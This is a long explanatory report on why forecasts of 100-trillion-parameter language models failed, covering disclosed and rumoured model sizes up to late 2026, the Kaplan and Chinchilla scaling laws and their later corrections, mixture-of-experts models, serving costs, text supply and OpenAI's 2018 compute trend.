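The parameter counts for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. Reuters gives only the total parameter counts for DeepSeek V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0.

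TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives Qwen3.8-Max 3.5 trillion parameters, while TecnoAndroid gives it 2.4 trillion. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Alibaba said that the model's successor, Qwen4-Max, had 2.4 trillion parameters, the same overall scale as Qwen3.8-Max, but used 25 percent fewer on each token, 71 billion (Singh 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*). That implies Qwen3.8-Max used about 95 billion per token (71 / 0.75), which matches TecnoAndroid's figure. TMTPost's article has other errors, such as crediting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

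Four of the models came out between October and early December 2026, and none is larger than Kimi K3. The French company Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October and had published the parameters for public download by 1 November, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). On 3 December the Shanghai company MiniMax opened M4 to paying customers and said it hoped to publish the parameters within weeks, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

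MAI-Base-2 is a less clear case because outsiders could not yet test how good it was. Exame (2026) reported that Microsoft had pre-trained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors in 38 days, but was still adjusting it in mid-October and had not released it. The training run shows that Microsoft can train a model of that size.

### Growth, decline and renewed growth

The size of leading models did not rise steadily over these years. PaLM set the record for dense models in 2022, and no developer is known to have disclosed a larger one since. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released more than two years later, has a quarter fewer parameters.

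OpenAI's models probably shrank as well. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If the leaks about GPT-4 are right, these leading models were between a ninth and a quarter of its size.

Neither company had published a parameter count, so Erdil estimated the models' sizes from how quickly they produced text and what customers paid for it, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. The method is rough, because better software or a thinner profit margin would also make a model look smaller than it is. But the published counts for other models fit his conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, among the strongest openly available models at the end of 2024, had little more than a third as many parameters as the leaked total for GPT-4.

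Total parameter counts began to rise again in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached one trillion parameters that July, and Alibaba's preview of Qwen-3-Max passed one trillion in September (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). DeepSeek launched its first trillion-parameter model in April 2026. Chang cites a report by the Chinese broker Donghai Securities, which found that Chinese developers were quickly abandoning the smaller models popular in 2023 and 2024. Kimi K3 then had 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

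Active parameter counts have not returned to their earlier peak. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters on each token, the most of any mixture-of-experts model in the table with a published active count. GPT-3 used 175 billion in 2020, Llama 3.1 used 405 billion and PaLM used 540 billion.

Most of that fall came when developers switched from dense models to mixtures of experts, and some have since raised the number of active parameters. Between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, the active count grew by a factor of 3.25, slightly more than the total did. At Alibaba, the active count fell by a quarter from one model to the next while the total stayed the same.

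Because of the switch, "a trillion parameters" no longer implies the amount of computation it did when Huang spoke. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about ten times GPT-3's training compute and about a seventh of the estimate that Metaculus accepted for GPT-4. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, 31 times as much.

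### Where Kimi K3 keeps its parameters

The dimensions on Moonshot's model card show how a model can store so much and use so little of it. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. For each token, the router in a layer selects 16. If an expert has the usual three grids of parameters, each 3,584 by 3,072, it holds about 33 million. The experts then account for nearly the whole model:

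33 million × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters stored

33 million × 16 experts × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion parameters used on each token

The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that process every token, such as attention and two additional experts per layer.

If Moonshot doubled the number of experts in each layer and still selected 16, the model would store about 5.5 trillion parameters and do almost the same amount of arithmetic on each token. Reaching 100 trillion this way would take about 33,000 experts per layer. That number is large but not absurd, since Alibaba's experimental M6-10T already had 10,240 per layer in 2021.

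Each parameter also takes less storage than it used to. Developers used to store each one in two bytes, but Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to use a format that takes about half a byte. Amazon offers Ergo in both formats, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the downloads at 2.22 terabytes and 626 gigabytes. In the smaller format, 100 trillion parameters would fill about 57 terabytes instead of 200. Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 processors with fast connections between them.

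### Unconfirmed sizes and models in training

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so the largest model in use may be bigger than Kimi K3. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters and its Fable 5 at about 5 trillion. Anthropic has released both models but has not confirmed either figure.

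Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 performs worse overall than Fable 5. Fable 5 could be better because it is larger, but better data or training could explain the gap equally well.

Other reports and statements concern models that were still in training or only planned.

| Model | Parameters | Source of the figure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 8 trillion | industry estimates in the Financial Times | released, size unconfirmed |
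| Fable 5 | about 5 trillion | industry estimates in the Financial Times | released, size unconfirmed |
| ByteDance's next large model | up to 10 trillion | unnamed sources in the Financial Times | no known release |
| xAI's largest planned model | 10 trillion | Elon Musk, April 2026 | no known release |
| Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 | 5 to 10 trillion | Alibaba's roadmap | planned |

Reports disagree on how far ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had got. The Financial Times wrote on 7 August that the company was already pre-training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, but Reuters could not verify this. A day earlier, 陈 and 高 (2026), in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, had reported only that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion. They said the plan was at an early stage and might never lead to a release, and someone close to the team compared it to a gamble.

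The Financial Times said pre-training usually takes three to six months, so even by its account the model might not be finished until early 2027. In November, etnet's *【ＡＩ】傳張一鳴揚言字節AI最快2029年追平OpenAI與Anthropic* (2026) still described it as in pre-training, though it was repeating earlier reports. The article also says that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff their training datasets were still too small and that this was the most urgent problem.

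Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been slower than his announcements suggested. In April 2026 he listed models in training with up to 10 trillion parameters. The next large model he described in detail, Grok 4.8, has 2.5 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). He said in mid-September that it would finish training that week and move on to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that it was still unreleased on 10 November and that he was planning a limited rollout.

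Alibaba's plan is the best documented because the company announced it itself. TecnoAndroid reported that on 22 September Alibaba gave a range of 5 to 10 trillion parameters for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released two months later, stayed at 2.4 trillion.

In August, TMTPost reported a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and after the false rumour about GPT-4 there is little reason to rely on it.

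The forecasts of 100 trillion parameters were still far too high. If the estimate for Mythos 5 is right, the largest model in use has less than a twelfth of that number. If xAI or ByteDance completes a model with 10 trillion parameters, that model will have a tenth of the number Huang gave for 2023.

### How the forecasts resolve

Whether forecasts of a trillion parameters came true depends on what counts as a trillion-parameter model. The table lists a language model only if developers trained it. The last row also includes tests of whether a system could hold a network of a given size.

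| What counts | Largest disclosed | One trillion reached | 100 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters of a language model | 2.8 trillion, or 10 trillion including M6-10T | January 2021 | no |
| Active parameters of a language model | 540 billion (PaLM) | no | no |
| Parameters of a dense language model | 540 billion (PaLM) | no | no |
| Total parameters of any neural network | 174 trillion, in a test | by January 2021 | November 2021, in a test |

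The Switch Transformer reached a trillion total parameters only about 15 months after Rajbhandari and colleagues had called a model of that size inevitable. But their estimates were for a dense model, and seven years after their paper, no developer has disclosed a dense model that large.

A secret model could have a trillion active parameters, though this seems unlikely. The mixture-of-experts models with published active counts use between 2.4 and 5.5 percent of their parameters on each token. At those rates, a model with 8 trillion parameters would use 190 to 440 billion, at most about as many as Llama 3.1. It would have to use 12.5 percent to reach a trillion, more than twice the highest published share.

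Huang's forecast for 2022 holds only for total parameters. His forecast of 100 trillion by 2023 fails for total, active and dense counts. It was 1.7 orders of magnitude above the leaked total for GPT-4, probably the largest language model in general use at the end of 2023, and 2.3 above PaLM, the largest dense model. Comparing it with M6-10T reduces the error to 1.0, but treats a ten-day experiment as equivalent to a finished product.

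The 100-trillion forecast came true only if any neural network counts, including the recommender in Persia's capacity test. Huang was talking about language models, so it would be unreasonable to count his forecast as correct.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 24 percent chance that somebody would train a dense model of that size before 2026. Nobody is known to have done so.

One of the two forecasts still open is Time's, from 2023, that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections by about 2028. Starting from Kimi K3, total parameters would have to double every five and a half months to reach that number by the end of 2028. Moonshot's models doubled in size about every eight months between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and at that rate they would reach 100 trillion parameters around the start of 2030. Between the Switch Transformer and Kimi K3, the doubling time was almost seven years, which would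 put the date at about 2061. Each projection is based on only two models, so neither date is reliable.

Liao Heng's forecast for Huawei, that Chinese laboratories would aim for 10 to 40 trillion parameters by September 2028, is much easier to meet. ByteDance's reported model and the top of Alibaba's range would both reach the forecast's lower end.

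## Why the same compute produced smaller models than forecast

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more text, because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters assumed that most new compute would go into larger models. The best research in 2020 supported that assumption, but in March 2022 a larger study found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. Many of them then began training smaller models on more text.

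With the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI could have trained a dense model with 11 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The 2022 study's recommendations would have put the same compute into a model with about 0.4 trillion parameters.

### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. For each amount of compute C, they looked for the number of parameters N and tokens D that gave the lowest error in predicting the next token. The best choice followed two power laws:

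N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised stopping training early, while the error was still about 10 percent above the lowest the model could reach, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

Developers went even further, making models larger without training them on more text. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

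Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their laws could not hold indefinitely. With the best use of compute (C), the error fell as C^-0.050, while the amount of training text (D) grew only as about C^0.27. The lowest error possible with a given amount of text followed a separate law, falling as D^-0.095. At that rate of text growth, the lowest possible error would fall only as about C^-0.03, so the first law would eventually predict a lower error than the text allowed.

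"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its scaling law would break down at roughly one trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Anyone who used the law to forecast a model with 100 trillion parameters was extending it well past that point.

### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team estimated the best size in three ways:

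1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they then picked the run with the lowest error.
2. They fixed nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each. A larger model then gets fewer tokens, so a chart of error against size has a valley, and the lowest point marks the best size.
3. They fitted a formula for the error to the results of all the runs.

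"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. They gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio came to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

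The team compared the two laws at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan's law gave a best size of 4.68 billion parameters and the new law gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same proportions and settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower error.

For their main test, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as DeepMind had spent on Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. It also predicted the last word of a passage more accurately than Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times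 its size.

This comparison is less reliable than the small one. The team also used a slightly different training method and mix of text for Chinchilla, and its training text, four times as large, is more likely to include some of the test material. They had only two comparable runs at that scale. But Chinchilla's advantage on MMLU is large, and the team had predicted from the 400 smaller runs that it would perform better.

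In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for June 2023, and their average prediction was 63.4 percent. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early, with fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters. Models improved faster than these forecasters expected, even though they grew much more slowly than the chip makers expected.

### Where the exponent comes from

The third method is the easiest to follow in detail. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the error L has three parts:

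L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second part is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited text. A, B, α and β are constants the team fitted to the results.

For a dense model C = 6ND, so the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves only N to choose:

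L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the second part and increases the third. The error is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when:

αA/N^α = βB × (6N/C)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so with a hundred times the compute, the best model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens. An exponent of 0.73 would require β to be 2.7 times α, meaning that extra tokens would reduce their part of the error much faster than extra parameters would reduce theirs.

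Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake in this fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed, and the paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the model the team actually built. The corrected formula is:

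L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" estimates that the best parameter count grows as compute raised to the power 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.51. For Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, its fit gives a best size of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

The corrected formula can also estimate how good a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have been. The table gives the two avoidable parts of the error for four models. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

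| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Extra error from size | Extra error from text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | about 6 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | about 6 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 100 trillion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.139 |
| 1.4 trillion parameters, 22 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

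A model with 100 trillion parameters trained on GPT-3's text would have been only slightly better than Chinchilla, despite using 300 times the compute. Almost all its remaining error would come from the shortage of text, which adding parameters can't fix. A developer could get the same result with about 1/150 of the compute by choosing the best model size.

These are extrapolations, since the largest model in the data had 16 billion parameters. The 100-trillion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens, would probably do worse than the formula suggests because it would have 0.003 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the errors in those runs were far higher than the formula gives.

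### What trillion-parameter models would need

Hoffmann and colleagues published a table of how much compute and training text make each of several model sizes the best choice. The rows below come from their first method.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion |
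| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 216 trillion |

The second method gives similar figures, with 26.5 trillion tokens for one trillion parameters and 292 trillion tokens for 10 trillion parameters. The third method's figures are several times higher, but they were calculated with the faulty constants.

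By this table, OpenAI should have used 12 times as much compute for a model of GPT-3's size. A dense model with a trillion parameters becomes worthwhile only at about six times the compute estimated for GPT-4, which helps explain why leading dense models such as PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B stayed below that size. Each tenfold increase in size takes about a hundred times the compute, so 100 trillion parameters would need about 10³⁰ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that even these figures might overstate how large models should be, because the best size grew slightly more slowly as compute increased at the upper end of their data.

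### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decrease for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so models they evaluated after far fewer tokens had not yet benefited from it. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, that the earlier team extrapolated from unfinished training.

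Later experiments suggest other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets.

| Setup, with each change added to the last | Exponent for size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
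| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88 and got 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text the program processes before each change to the parameters.

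The last layer turns the model's result into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the arithmetic by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90 percent for the smallest, which distorts the trend across model sizes. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The small models should have finished training by then. The long warm-up made them appear to need more text than they did, so the need for text appeared to grow slowly as models got larger.

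Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate decrease explained the discrepancy, but it changed the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues matched the Chinchilla result without it.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the difference between the two laws to the table that converts tokens into numbers, which Kaplan's team left out of their parameter counts. In a model with 10 million other parameters, that table doubles the total. Applying Kaplan's way of counting to small models simulated with the Chinchilla formula produced an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In an experiment with five tiny models, the exponent was 0.74 with Kaplan's count and 0.49 with the full count.

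The two explanations overlap because both involve components that make up a large share of a model only when it is small. They weigh the causes differently, but both support the Chinchilla exponent. The earlier scaling law, which encouraged developers to build enormous models, therefore resulted partly from measurements of very small models.

### How firm the 20-to-1 ratio is

The exponent of about one half has held up well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives 0.52 for parameters and 0.48 for tokens. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the models' dimensions. They repeated the analysis with each of three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at around 20.

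The ratio is less certain than the exponent. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second method is biased because the valley in the error is not a true parabola, and because researchers often do not centre their test models on its lowest point. Its reanalysis of Meta's Llama 3 experiments found that the method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent, so the best model for the same compute would be about 1.6 times as large as the method suggested. The mistake wasted only 6.5 percent of the compute, because the valley is fairly flat near the bottom.

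*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about the Chinchilla formula, which treats size and text as independent, so that adding parameters helps equally whether text is scarce or plentiful. The team at Meta found that increasing both together reduces the error by more than the formula allows. They raised the sum of the formula's size and text terms to a fitted power, and the new version's predictions of the error in unseen runs were usually 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. At the compute used for the largest models, the two formulas' best ratios of text to parameters differed by a factor of up to 100.

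Even an error that large would not make the forecasts correct. For a given amount of compute, the best model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio of training tokens to parameters. If the right ratio were 0.2 instead of 20, the best dense model for GPT-4's compute would have about 4 trillion parameters, still a twenty-fifth of 100 trillion.

### Dividing up the forecast's error

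No 100-trillion-parameter model appeared, both because developers had less compute than such a model needs and because they used what they had differently. These laws help separate the two reasons. The table shows the size of the dense model that each approach would give with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rounded estimate for GPT-4, and with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what outsiders estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. These sizes are illustrations, not estimates of the actual sizes of GPT-4 or Grok 4.

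| How the developer chooses the amount of text | Size at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2023) | Size at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (2025) | Compute needed for 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens, as for GPT-3 | 11 trillion | 278 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Kaplan's exponent, starting from GPT-3 | 3.6 trillion | 38 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

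Huang's forecast of 100 trillion parameters for 2023 is about 245 times the size in the bottom row. If he was assuming GPT-3's amount of training text, a shortage of compute explains a factor of nine (100 trillion against 11 trillion), and the change in how developers used compute explains the remaining factor of 27 (11 trillion against 0.4 trillion).

That division depends on the starting assumption, which Huang never stated. Even Kaplan's law called for more text as models grew. If he had been following it, the shortage of compute would account for a factor of 28 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of only nine. Under either assumption, neither cause alone explains the miss.

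By 2025 a leading developer had nearly three times the compute needed to train a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on GPT-3's text. Kaplan's exponent gives 38 trillion parameters for that compute, and the constants his team published give more, about 70 to 110 trillion depending on the adjustment for batch size. If developers had kept believing the 2020 law and it had continued to hold, somebody might have built a brain-sized dense model about two years after Huang's deadline. The same compute is enough to train 2 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

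Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, allows a check against a real case. Czech and colleagues give its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For that compute, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 560 billion parameters, while Kaplan's exponent implies 5.8 trillion. The first estimate is much closer, as expected, because Meta had run its own scaling experiments with one of the Chinchilla methods. The result still confirms that developers chose model sizes this way.

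### The cost of serving a model

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute later needed to run the model for customers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as it stays in use.

A company can therefore save money by training a smaller model for longer than the ratio suggests. By the corrected formula, a dense model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's error if trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but serving each token would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training compute after the company had served about 2.5 trillion tokens.

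Developers have trained small models on far more tokens per parameter than this. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that kept improving when trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, that is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Serving costs help explain why leading models probably shrank in 2024. They explain less of the failure to reach 100 trillion parameters, because Czech and colleagues write that developers still often train the largest models in a family close to the compute-optimal ratio. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, which makes it only about 30 percent smaller than a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter. But if a developer had trained a dense model with 100 trillion parameters, generating each token would have cost about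 245 times as much as with a 0.4-trillion-parameter model, and few customers would have paid for that.

### The supply of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens. In 2024 Villalobos and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated that usable public text written by people totaled about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Even the top of that range is only half of what the model would need.

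Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues went through Wikipedia 3.4 times when training Chinchilla. But at the central estimate, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need almost seven passes through the whole supply. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high-quality, which rules out adding whatever text is left.

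The supply of text did not keep developers from training larger models in 2023, though. A compute-optimal dense model needs about 8 trillion tokens at GPT-4's compute and about 41 trillion at the compute estimated for Grok 4 in 2025, both well below the estimated stock of 300 trillion. A model that used the whole stock would have about 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, more than 50 times the estimate for Grok 4. The supply of text therefore matters more for future forecasts than for those already tested.

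### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend part of their compute on reinforcement learning, after the model has learned to predict text. That leaves less for pre-training, but the effect on size is modest because the best size grows only with the square root of compute. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the best dense model would have 1.4 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion. If nine-tenths did, it would still have more than 0.6 trillion.

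Reinforcement learning also favours smaller models because the model has to write many answers during training, and each token takes about as much compute to generate as one served to a customer. This probably strengthens the case for keeping active parameters low, but it came too late to explain why the forecasts for 2023 failed.

### Why total parameters rose again

All these calculations concern dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can add experts without using much more training compute. Adding them is worthwhile only if the extra parameters reduce the error enough to justify storing them.

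In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study by Clark and others which found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. But they pointed out that Clark's team, like Kaplan's, had trained every model on the same number of tokens, and so might have underestimated the benefit.

Newer work is more favourable to sparse models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) follows a 2025 study by Abnar and others in extending the Chinchilla formula to them. It keeps the terms for size and text, with N now the total number of parameters, and adds two terms that depend on sparsity, or how much of the model stays idle on each token. When sparsity is zero, the model is dense and the size and text terms have their original form. The researchers fitted the formula to their own runs and calculated the best model for five amounts of compute. At each amount, a sparser model had more total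 parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower error.

Active parameters still have to grow with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives this from theory, assuming that training compute is proportional to active parameters times the amount of data. The paper's upper bound on the error is smallest when both grow with compute, with data growing somewhat faster. A proof about an upper bound is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the result is close to the Chinchilla rule, with active parameters in place of total parameters.

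Moonshot's Kimi K2 fits this pattern. It took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which at 20 tokens per parameter would suit a dense model with about 160 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has six times as many parameters in total (a trillion) but uses only a fifth as many (32 billion) on each token. Moonshot trained it on 484 tokens per active parameter, or 15.5 per total parameter. If the leaks are right, GPT-4 similarly has over four times as many parameters as the 0.4 trillion in the dense calculation but uses fewer than 0.4 trillion on each token.

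Sparse models therefore let total parameter counts grow again without the compute that dense models of the same size would need. But larger models also have more parameters to move and store. When Alibaba trained M6-10T at full size, most of the time went to moving parameters rather than to arithmetic. Every parameter also needs storage for as long as the model is in service. Moonshot recommends 64 processors for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At that ratio, a single copy of a 100-trillion-parameter model would need about 2,300 processors, even if it used no more parameters on each token than Kimi K3 does.

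## How forecasts of training compute did

Training compute should be easier to forecast than model size, because developers can split the same compute between parameters and text in very different ways. Several compute forecasts came close to what developers later used. But the best-known one, a trend OpenAI published in 2018, overshoots GPT-4's estimated training compute by a factor of more than 4,000, a much larger error than Huang's.

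### OpenAI's 2018 trend

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The original wording, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months. At either rate, compute grows more than tenfold a year. It had increased more than 300,000-fold over the period, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go.

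The chart, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of processors by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually 33 percent. For AlexNet it could do both:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds × 6 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

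2 processors × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of 6 arises the same way as in the formula for language models. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000 gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 1.6 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI did not predict a figure for any later year. It wrote that the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to feel confident that it would stop soon. It also said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Extending the line to GPT-4's release is thus a test of the trend rather than of a promise by OpenAI. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023 is 65 months:

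65 months / 3.4 months ≈ 19.1 doublings

1.6 × 10²³ × 2^19.1 ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The estimate that Metaculus accepted for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the trend is 3.6 orders of magnitude too high.

The trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" had failed long before 2023. On that trend, the largest run by May 2020 should have used more than 550 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much. Lyzhov (2021) put the increase at 1.5 times in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI's article came out.

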